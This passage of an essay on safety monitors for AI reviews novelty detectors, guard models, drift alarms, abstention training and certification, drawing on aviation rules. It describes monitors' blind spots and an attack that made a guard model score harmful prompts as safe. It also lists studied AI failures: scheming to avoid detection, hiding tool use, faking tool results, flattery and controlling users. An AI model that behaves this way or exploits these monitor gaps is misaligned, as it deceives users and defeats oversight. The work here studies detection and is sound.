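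Plaut intends the method as part of an agent's alignment training, which may continue while the agent is in use. The designer would make the agent uncertain about its true objective, so that asking for help is a way to learn what it should be pursuing. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help, but he doesn't intend the method as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after deployment.

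This gives an agent a reason to ask only if training succeeds in making it uncertain. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin without asking because training had given it a definite but wrong goal, not because it was trying to deceive anyone. For an agent like that, or one that hides its uncertainty, a monitor that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation would have to request help.

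## Flagging unfamiliar behaviour in language models

To flag unfamiliar behaviour in a language model, an operator has to choose a reference distribution smaller than the model's training data, such as the conversations used to train and test a safety monitor. The training text covers so much of the internet that nobody can say exactly what is in it, and developers seldom publish it, so the operator can't simply define "unfamiliar" as absent from the training data.

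Premise 1 then becomes a limit on how many harmful responses the monitor passes in conversations like those. Premise 2 requires a detector to flag kinds of harm the monitor never learned to recognise. Premise 3 requires it to tolerate harmless novelty, which users of a general-purpose model produce all the time. The usual fallbacks under premise 4 are to block the response or send the conversation to a reviewer.

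An unfamiliar prompt, such as a request written in a cipher, can get a model to do something it would normally refuse. A model can also give an unfamiliar response to an ordinary prompt. Some questions have no known answer even though their wording is ordinary. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. A novelty score is unlikely to help with that question.

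### New kinds of failure in MOOD

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called Misalignment Out Of Distribution (MOOD), which is unrelated to the crystal study of the same name. Commercial monitors have learned from examples of most known failures, so testing them on those failures can't show how they handle new ones. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on 85,164 labelled conversations, chosen to exclude seven known kinds of failure. The underlying language models may have read about such failures in their original training text, but the researchers argue that this matters little because models learn which behaviour is acceptable mostly in later training.

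Each monitor starts with a guard model, a classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues added two novelty scores. One is perplexity, which measures how surprising the conversation's words are, on average, to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal features and those of safe conversations. The combined score is

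$$S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

They chose the largest λ that didn't make the monitor miss more of the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they used no examples of the new failures to choose it. They then set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations from the reference distribution. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that the monitors flagged when built on Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model.

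| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
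| Extreme flattery at the expense of truth | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raised average recall, the share of unsafe conversations flagged, from 38.8% to 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and to 45.7% with both scores. These averages include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. For the seven new kinds alone, average recall rose from 31% to 39%, so the best monitor missed about 61% of new failures, more than the 55% in the error budget.

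In the first four rows the prompts are unlike those in training, and in the next three only the responses are. The best monitor caught an average of 18% of failures with unfamiliar prompts and 67% of those with unfamiliar responses. The second rate is probably higher because flattery and control resemble harm the guard model had already learned to recognise. When Feng and colleagues plotted a guard model's features, conversations involving flattery and control lay along the same line that separated familiar safe conversations from unsafe ones.

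Perplexity was good at detecting flattery because many of the words were surprising. It was bad at detecting when a model lied about a tool, because only a few words were unusual and they barely changed the average. An ensemble of five guard models was no better than one, because their outputs were nearly the same.

### False alarms and larger monitors

The monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili, but only 2.7% of conversations in which the model lied about a missing or failed tool. The novelty it measured was mostly not the kind that matters for premise 2. If 1% of ordinary traffic were in Swahili, its false alarms would nearly double. The guard model flagged none of the Swahili conversations by itself, and only 10.9% when combined with perplexity alone.

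Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut its false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing average recall. The repair is easy once someone has read the flagged conversations and found them harmless, but the next unfamiliar language or subject may need another repair. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired detector would miss them.

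Feng and colleagues found that adding detectors could help more than using a much larger guard model. With both scores, a monitor built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had an average recall of 36.7%, against 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times larger. This didn't hold for the Gemma models, where the smallest monitor reached 34.8% with both scores and the largest guard model reached 40.4% alone. The benefit was also larger when the monitors could flag more safe conversations. The best combination raised average recall from 33.7% to 36.0% when they could flag 0.5% of safe conversations, and from 44.1% to 56.3% when they could flag 2%.

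More varied training data helped too. For each kind of failure, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on examples of the other six. Recall for the kind left out averaged 52%, compared with 39% for the best monitor with detectors. Part of the gain is because some of the seven kinds resemble each other. Recall for scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall for insecure code reached only 1.9%.

### What 45% recall means for a guarantee

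Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a new kind of failure, and the monitor catches 39% of them. The rate of missed failures falls to about one in 16,000 conversations, and the monitor raises roughly 250 false alarms for every failure it catches. This is an improvement, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the rate of missed failures, because nobody knows how common new failures will be.

The average also applies to future failures only if their mix resembles the benchmark's. If the next failure resembles insecure code, the monitor with both scores will flag it 0.6% of the time, less often than it flags ordinary safe conversations. An operator who needs a guarantee would have to assume that the monitor misses nearly every failure.

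Partial recall is more useful for discovering that a failure exists. If a model begins to flatter users in a new way and the monitor flags 60% of cases, reviewers will probably see an example soon and can add it to the training data. This works only if the early failures do little harm and the monitor doesn't miss nearly all failures of that kind.

### Modelling acceptable prompts

Guard models learn from examples of harm. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) instead model only acceptable prompts and flag anything that differs enough from them. Their system, T3, learned from about 40,000 ordinary requests to AI assistants.

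T3 uses three embedding models, each of which turns a prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. From each list, T3 calculates four measures based on nearest neighbours. One is whether the new prompt lies about as close to some safe prompt as that safe prompt's own neighbours do. T3 then fits a density model to these 12 measures on safe prompts, and gives a new prompt a high novelty score where the density is low. Some measures also use the other prompts in the batch, so a prompt's score can depend on them.

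Two versions of T3 flagged between 2% and 21% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful examples in six collections of toxic text. Specialised guard models mostly did much worse. T3 had to flag 16% to 17% of safe prompts to catch the same share of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and between 45% and 88% for five other collections of attacks and difficult requests. On HarmBench, T3 had to flag at least 58%, while one version of the guard model Llama Guard had to flag 36%. On OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals of harmless but sensitive requests, T3's false-alarm rate was 22% to 25%, against 15% for Llama Guard.

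An operator with only safe data couldn't reproduce these operating points, because finding the threshold that catches 95% of harmful examples requires harmful examples. The toxicity results may also overstate how well T3 detects harm, because the harmful texts and safe prompts came from different sources and T3 could have separated them partly by style.

Ganguly and colleagues tested one alternative to that explanation with an attack that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 caught 95% of them while flagging 4.4% of safe prompts. But on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from a public dataset, no method did much better than guessing. Even the preferred responses contained a lot of abusive language, and the two responses in a pair often differed by only a few words. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on choosing the safe examples carefully.

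Detection is also easier when acceptable use is narrow. When the acceptable prompts were mathematics problems and the others were about subjects such as philosophy or cooking, nearly every detector worked well. A company that deploys a language model as a mathematics tutor can therefore define familiar prompts much more easily than one that offers a general assistant.

### Alarms for deployed safety classifiers

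An operator can monitor the distribution of a guard model's scores instead of judging each conversation separately. Leong (2026) tested this on four guard models in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Leong set each alarm threshold using 50 streams of harmless prompts.

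Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The monitor correctly detected the change in 86.8% of 800 runs, after an average of about 40 prompts with the shorter window. It raised an alarm in every run, but the remaining runs counted as failures because the alarm came too early or also went off on a matching stream where nothing had changed. Between 2% and 9.5% of the unchanged streams caused false alarms, depending on the guard model.

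An alarm doesn't show that the guard model has become less accurate. In one kind of test, the software cut long texts to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of the examples labelled harmful, and the alarm still went off. Variety among harmless prompts can also trigger it. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, the false-alarm rate for one guard model rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

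The monitor can also miss a successful attack. In one test, attackers added text that made a guard model score harmful prompts as safe. Those scores looked like the reference scores for harmless prompts, and the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs.

After an alarm, a second component adjusts the guard model's conformal prediction sets, and the system abstains unless a set contains exactly one label, "safe" or "unsafe". The component estimates density ratios from unlabelled inputs and uses them to reweight the calibration scores. The table shows coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts, with a target of 90%.

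| Guard model | Before the change | After, unadjusted | After, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting failed for three of the four because their features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the calibration set had only 300 examples. The model that estimated the ratios could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same lowest permitted weight, and equal weights have almost no effect. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions fixed this on a collection of real jailbreaks, where coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

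Even then, the theorem for weighted conformal prediction doesn't apply, because Leong's version only estimates the density ratios, limits them to between 0.1 and 10, and always gives the new input a weight of 1 instead of its own ratio. A more basic problem is that all the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones were labelled harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't show how a guard model scores harmful ones.

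The system could also achieve high coverage by abstaining often, since a set containing both labels always includes the right one. Leong didn't measure how often it abstained.

### Certified thresholds under shift

Many companies use language models to choose from a fixed list, such as which department should receive a customer's message. These tasks have clear right answers, so the selective risk is easy to measure. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a model can abstain often enough to keep its error rate below a limit when the inputs change.

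Their system predicts mistakes from the model's uncertainty and the probability the model gives to valid answers. For the smaller of two models, it also checks whether the model's choice changes when the options are reordered. It certifies a threshold on labelled data with the same kind of search as Kotte. A separate detector measures how far each input is from familiar ones and, if a stricter threshold is available, applies it to unfamiliar inputs.

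The nine shifted environments included new subjects, changes in how often each answer was right, requests that fitted none of the main options, and altered lists of options. Saeed and colleagues trained each model three times, which gave 27 tests per model. The table shows the results for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters at a target error rate of 10%.

| Rule for abstaining | Answered share (0.6B / 4B) | Errors among answers (0.6B / 4B) | Limit exceeded, out of 27 (0.6B / 4B) |
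|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% / 60.1% | 5.2% / 6.2% | 4 / 6 |
| Certified threshold on the highest probability | 43.4% / 55.5% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal sets with one option | 53.6% / 73.8% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
| SHIFT-JEV with the stricter threshold for every input | 32.8% / 52.7% | 5.8% / 3.8% | 3 / 2 |

SHIFT-JEV's average error rate was well below 10%, but some individual environments exceeded the limit. For the larger model, five of the six violations came from one of the three training runs, so an operator who deployed that version would have broken the limit in most environments. Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for shifts the system hasn't seen. The rule in the last row looks safer, but they found it by analysing the results afterwards and recommend testing it again.

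With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit, because it abstained on every shifted input with the smaller model and answered only 1.4% of shifted inputs with the larger one. The calibration set was too small to certify a threshold unless the observed error rate was below about 2% to 3%.

The novelty detector contributed very little. A score based only on distance from familiar inputs had an AUROC of 0.54 for predicting the smaller model's errors and 0.50 for the larger model's, which is little or no better than guessing. Some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some exam questions that looked familiar. When the researchers removed the right answer from the list, leaving only wrong choices, SHIFT-JEV abstained on only about 40% of those inputs.

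### Questions without a known answer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether language models abstain without a separate detector. They assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some of the questions have answers that are unknown, out of date or a matter of opinion. Others rest on a false premise, or leave the facts or the user's intention unclear. They counted a response as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

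Among the 20 models tested in AbstentionBench, including GPT-4o and o1, larger models abstained hardly more reliably than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. They sometimes expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem is unsolvable but don't abstain. A carefully written instruction made the AbstentionBench models abstain more often, much as Bonagiri and colleagues' prompt made agents quit.

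Those models are now old, but later work has found a related problem with confidence scores. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compares questions that a model answers wrongly with questions that have no answer. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, confidence was lower for both than for correct answers, but it barely distinguished the two. The difference affects the choice of fallback. A search engine or a stronger model may help with a fact the model doesn't know, but the dog's owner needs to be asked what the dog weighs. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tests whether models can tell questions nobody can answer from questions beyond their own ability.

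Testers can create unfamiliar questions by inventing concepts to ask about. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' responses to questions about non-existent concepts reliably predict how they handle rare real ones. Developers can therefore produce test questions easily, although the results show only average behaviour on the kinds of concept they invent.

Some recent models guess less on factual questions than earlier ones did. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the firm reported that all but three models were more likely to answer falsely than correctly. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis attributed part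 of that Google model's improvement to fewer such guesses.

When two models are equally accurate, the one with the higher hallucination rate has the higher selective risk. Suppose each answers 60% of questions correctly. If one guesses on 60% of the rest, about 29% of its answers are wrong. If the other guesses on 5%, about 3% are wrong. But a low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model can guess rarely by declining nearly every question. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with only a billion parameters.

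### Training models to stop guessing

Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards only correct answers. A wrong guess scores the same as abstaining, so the model should always guess. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a fallback such as "I don't know". A model that maximised the average reward would answer whenever its chance of being right was above c, which is Chow's rule again.

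Standard training methods often didn't learn this. In a maze with an easy safe exit, one of them almost never took the exit when c was 0.1, and always took it when c was 0.3 or more. Once a model almost always does the same thing, it rarely tries the alternatives, and the training signal that would correct it nearly vanishes. Arora and colleagues therefore maximise a different quantity for each problem,

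$$(1-c)\log p_S+c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of success and $p_E$ the probability of an error. The first term falls steeply as success becomes very unlikely, so the model can't drift into always giving up.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, this cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The original model solved at most 20.9% of the problems, so the cautious model solved at most 17.8%. At least a third of the answers the cautious model gave were therefore wrong.

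The new objective still leaves some room for guessing. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, and p is below c, the model maximizes the objective by attempting the problem with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p). At c = 0.8, the most cautious setting in the experiment, the optimal model would attempt a nearly hopeless problem about 20% of the time.

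## What a standard between average case and worst case would require

An average-case guarantee covers the distribution the tester sampled, and a worst-case guarantee covers every possible input. Christiano wanted a worst-case guarantee for malign failures because a single one might be irreversible. Detection with abstention could support a guarantee in between, a limit on how often a system does harm across a stated range of conditions.

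### The candidate standard

Let $\mathcal Q$ be a stated class of deployment distributions. With confidence 1 − δ, a system meets the standard if all of these hold:

1. For every Q in $\mathcal Q$, the system takes an unflagged harmful action on at most a share ε of inputs.
2. The detector flags at most a share α of inputs from P.
3. The fallback meets its own safety requirement, for example that it causes harm on at most a share φ of the inputs passed to it.

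$$\Pr_Q[\text{harmful and not flagged}]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } Q\in\mathcal Q,\qquad \Pr_P[\text{flagged}]\le\alpha$$

The limit on false alarms applies only to P. After a large shift, the detector may flag most inputs, and the total harm rate could then be nearly ε + φ.

The choice of $\mathcal Q$ determines how demanding the standard is. If $\mathcal Q$ contains only P, the first condition is an ordinary average-case bound. If $\mathcal Q$ contains every distribution, it includes those that always produce the same input. On such a distribution, a deterministic system does unflagged harm either always or never, so any ε below 1 forbids unflagged harm on any input.

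### Three versions

**Listed kinds of novelty.** The class contains P, every source on a list of others such as fog or a new camera, and every mixture of these. The harm rate on a mixture is a weighted average of the rates on its sources, so an assessor can test each source separately. Suppose the list has 20 sources, ε is 0.1% and the required confidence is 95%. By Langford's formula, with δ divided among the 21 sources including P, each source needs about 6,000 tests, or 127,000 in total. In every test, the system must either flag the input or handle it without harm.

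The assessor's harder job is to check that the fog in the tests resembles the fog the system will encounter, and that the list is complete. The system has no protection against novelty that isn't on the list, and the best monitor in MOOD missed about 61% of the kinds of failure it hadn't been trained on.

**Any distribution the operator can sample.** The operator must be able to collect unlabelled inputs from the distribution, Q, before the system acts on them, as in PQ learning. Because the abstention rule changes with each batch, the assessor has to approve the procedure that produces the rule, not just test a finished system. The assessor must check that each batch fairly represents the inputs that follow it, and that the operator repeats the procedure when the inputs change. The assessor must also check that a fixed rule from the class the proof assumes determines whether an action is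 harmful, which is much harder to establish.

Such a standard would also require a huge amount of data. Rejectron's theorem requires about 60 million labelled examples to limit errors to 1% for a very simple class of rules, and limiting them to one in a million would take over 100 million times as many.

**An adaptive opponent** chooses each input after seeing what the system did with earlier ones. Q is then no longer fixed, so the first condition becomes a cap of εT on unflagged harmful actions in T rounds. The assessor has to start with the threat model, including whether the opponent influenced the system's training. Surviving a set of attacks is weak evidence, so the assessor would want a proof that covers the whole threat model. If the proof relies on the system learning from its mistakes, the assessor also has to check that someone discovers and reports each mistake.

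With a known P and a simple class of rules, the bound for sequential prediction allows about 480 mistakes in a million rounds, or an ε of about 0.05%. However, the opponent can choose when those mistakes happen.

### Neural networks in aircraft

Aviation has the closest regulated equivalent. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, on two reports on how to certify neural networks. The first appeared in 2020 and used camera-based landing guidance as its example. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), came from a project that ended in 2021 and describes a camera system for detecting other aircraft.

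Their safety argument begins with a bound on the average error in flight, which, like the PAC-style bound, holds only if the inputs in flight come from the same distribution as the development data. They therefore want a monitor to check the inputs, and suggest several kinds of check:

- whether altitude, speed, location and time of day are within the planned ranges
- whether the image, or any part of it, is too dark or has too little contrast
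- whether a learned detector finds the image unfamiliar.

The learned detector is included because the simpler checks may miss some changes. Even a simple correction can hide a problem. For example, software can brighten a dark image to a normal level, but the image may still contain less information than one taken in daylight.

Cima and colleagues ask developers to estimate the residual probability that out-of-distribution data gets past the monitor. In the error budget, this is a·m, the share of inputs that are novel and missed. Their public report doesn't include this estimate for the aircraft detector, and omits the fault trees because they are confidential.

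Their hazard assessment shows how useful a flag can be, because it rates the loss of the traffic detector by whether anyone is warned and whether another aircraft is on a collision course.

| Situation | System advises a pilot | Aircraft flies itself |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| No warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
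| No warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

A warning lowers the severity by one or two classes in every case. For the piloted aircraft, this assumes a warned crew will be ready to look for traffic themselves. The ratings for failures without a warning assume that having the system doesn't make pilots less alert, which is doubtful given how people behave when they are the fallback for other automated systems.

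Cima and colleagues reject the idea that a monitor and a fallback can generally replace guarantees on the network itself. The industry standard ASTM F3269-17 describes such a design, in which a trusted monitor checks an unproven system and switches to a trusted backup. At the time of their report, EASA did not accept the standard as a way to comply with its rules.

One objection is that a simple, safe backup may not exist, since even stopping can be dangerous on a runway. Recognising danger may also require a monitor as complex as the system it watches, and switching to the backup can create new failures. Cima and colleagues see failed arrangements of the same kind in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Even a perfect monitor would only ensure that someone notices failures, however often they happen. Cima and colleagues therefore want a high level of assurance for the network,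 the tracking software and the monitor together.

### EASA's rules in late 2026

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 to apply the requirements of the EU's AI Act to aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of 10 September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

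EASA also publishes non-binding guidance in a concept paper. In June 2026, it released a draft third issue (EASA, 2026), open for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent.

Much of this guidance depends on the operational domain, which describes the conditions a system is meant to handle, and the operational design domain, a more detailed version for the system's AI component. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the draft, explains that EASA uses these as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers can't trace a neural network's output to a written rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions they had declared the system could handle. For advanced automation, the draft also introduces an independent "operational oversight system" to take the place of a watchful person.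 Cima and colleagues' doubts about monitors also apply to this system.

In a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where their system's operational domain ends and what the system should not be used for. It also suggests asking whether the test evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator will detect drift and declining performance. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

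These questions cover much of what an assessor would need for the first version of the candidate standard, but they set no numerical limit on novel inputs that go undetected. Developers also need more help drawing the boundaries. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) says a key remaining challenge is to define the two domains and connect them to the networks developers build.

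### What a bounded domain supplies

A bounded domain gives the assessor a class $\mathcal Q$ to test. If a landing system may operate only by day, below a certain wind speed and at listed airports, anyone can tell whether a particular flight was inside the domain. A clock, a wind sensor and a GPS receiver can enforce those limits without using the network's features, so the miss rate for these kinds of novelty depends only on the instruments' reliability.

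The operator can also refuse to use the system elsewhere. The task has answers that don't depend on what the user wants, such as whether another aircraft is ahead. The fallback can be specific too, such as a pilot trained to land without the system.

Even so, testing every part of the domain takes many tests. If six conditions each have five bands, there are 15,625 combinations. Running 300 tests without an error in each, enough to bound the error rate there at 1%, would take about 4.7 million tests. Inputs also vary within each combination. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 numbers, and knowing that the altitude and time of day are normal reveals little about what the image shows.

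An open-ended assistant has no comparable boundary. Users value it partly because they can ask about things its developers didn't foresee, so a new subject or language is ordinary use. The harm an answer does can depend on who asked and what they do with it, which no instrument measures. An operator can create a boundary by restricting the assistant to one task, but then the assistant is no longer open-ended.

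EASA's draft concept paper reflects this difference. According to mefby, it covers large language models, with strict limits on how critical their use may be, but excludes artificial general intelligence as something that "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". Assessors outside aviation have less guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), says that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring deployed AI are nascent.

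### A small rate over a billion uses

If a system is used a billion times a day, a harm rate of one in a million still means 1,000 harmful actions a day. Limiting them to about one a year would require an ε of roughly 3 in a trillion, and showing that directly with 95% confidence would take about a trillion tests without a harmful action.

Defenders of the standard can reply that ε should depend on the number of uses and the severity of the harm, as aviation distinguishes minor from catastrophic failures. A thousand misleading answers a day may be tolerable if the alternative is worse, but a thousand deaths would not be. The standard also limits each day's harm separately, provided that day's distribution is in $\mathcal Q$, whereas an average over past use wouldn't prevent a sudden jump in harm when users' behaviour changes.

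This reply works for moderate harms. For severe harms at very high volume, no practical amount of testing can show that the rate is low enough, so the evidence has to come from something other than testing.

An error rate also doesn't show how failures cluster. Cima and colleagues point out that an error in one video frame may not recur in the next, and tracking software can smooth it over. If the network errs because it had little training data for that kind of scene, it will probably keep erring. An error rate of one frame in 1,000 could mean scattered mistakes or 1,000 consecutive bad frames in every million, which is a 50-second failure at 20 frames a second. For a system like this, the standard should limit harmful episodes as well as harmful frames.

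### Failures that cannot be undone

If a single failure would be irreversible, the chance of avoiding failure entirely is what matters. If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of completing a million actions without one is only 37%. Raising that to 99% requires a per-action failure chance, ε, of about one in 100 million.

One answer is to treat irreversible actions separately. A system could be required to get approval before deleting the last backup or making a large payment, even if the situation looks familiar. The guarantee then depends mostly on the fallback, which is reasonable if such actions are rare enough for people to review carefully. But someone has to identify these actions in advance, which is feasible for a fixed list of bank transactions and much harder for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. A series of individually harmless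 actions can also have an irreversible effect, as in Taylor's example of the trading program.

Another reply is that society already accepts small risks of irreversible harm. For large airliners, regulators' usual target for each type of catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. The comparison is fair for many uses of AI, but it is less convincing for the failures that worry Christiano most, which would remove people's ability to correct AI systems. After an air crash, investigators can still ground the other aircraft and repair the fault.

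### Detectors and models that fail together

To meet an airliner's target of one failure in a billion hours, engineers combine parts that fail rarely and independently. They don't verify the target by flying the airliner for three billion hours without a failure. If two components each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

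The errors of a detector and the model it monitors may not be independent. Suppose that, on novel inputs, the model is wrong 10% of the time and the detector misses 10%. The system then makes an unflagged error on 1% of novel inputs if the two kinds of error are independent, but on 10% if the model is wrong on exactly the inputs the detector misses. This can happen when the detector uses the model's own features, as in the example of dogs that look like cats to a classifier.

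A monitor is less likely to fail at the same time as the system it checks if designers give it different information. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a neural network finds the centre line of the runway. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation put it too far outside its safety margins, or if a conventional vision algorithm disagrees with the network. The monitor also includes a learned novelty detector, but the designers did not treat it as a trusted component. Different methods can still share a weakness. For example, sunlight in the camera could make both vision algorithms fail at once, but it would not affect satellite navigation.

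The assessor can avoid assuming independence by testing the complete system and counting only the errors that the system doesn't flag. The first version of the standard already requires this. But the assessor then can't multiply two modest failure rates to get a tiny one, so very small values of ε again require enormous numbers of tests.

### Failures on familiar inputs

Novelty detection does not protect against failures on ordinary inputs. In one of Daedalean's tests, a network for finding aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included helicopters whose rotor sits on a part shaped somewhat like a cone. Traffic cones are common at airfields, so a novelty detector could easily accept one as a normal input.

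The standard does cover such mistakes on average, because P belongs to $\mathcal Q$. Cima and colleagues also recommend measuring errors separately in different parts of the operating space, so that a good average can't hide a weak region. The cap on the density ratio can build this into the standard. Let $\mathcal Q$ include every distribution under which no input is more than ten times as common as under P. If the system does unflagged harm on at most 0.1% of inputs from P, it does so on at most 1% of inputs from any group that makes up at least a tenth of P.

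The bound quickly becomes useless as groups get rarer. A group that makes up one input in 10,000 could have a harm rate of 100% and add only 0.01 percentage points to the average. Malign failures could be confined to such a group, so defenders may have to concede that the bound doesn't rule out these failures and require other methods for them, such as those Christiano proposed.

### The case for using it anyway

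Proponents can argue for detection without claiming that it provides a complete guarantee. If the fallback is good and the realistic alternative is the same model without a monitor, preventing even a minority of new failures is a strong argument for installing a monitor.

As mefby explains, EASA's draft also says that a developer who can show that an AI system makes operations safer overall may qualify for a required assurance level one step lower. This reduction does not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions.

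Developers can also improve the system by training on flagged cases and adding them to the list of tested kinds. The best monitor in MOOD had an average detection rate of 39%. If a monitor caught each instance of a new failure independently at that rate, it would need 2.6 instances on average to raise the first flag, and it would have a 0.7% chance of missing ten in a row. At the 0.6% rate measured for insecure code, it would need about 170 instances on average.

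Perhaps the best argument for the standard is that it makes developers state their assumptions. Readers who see only an error rate have to guess where it applies. When the developer has to name the class $\mathcal Q$, an assessor can dispute that choice and an operator can monitor whether conditions stay within it. After an accident, investigators can check whether the conditions were outside $\mathcal Q$. If they were, the developer has to extend the class and test the system on it, or the operator has to keep the system out of those conditions. If the system exceeded its limit within $\mathcal Q$, the certificate was wrong, and other systems certified the same way may need checking too.
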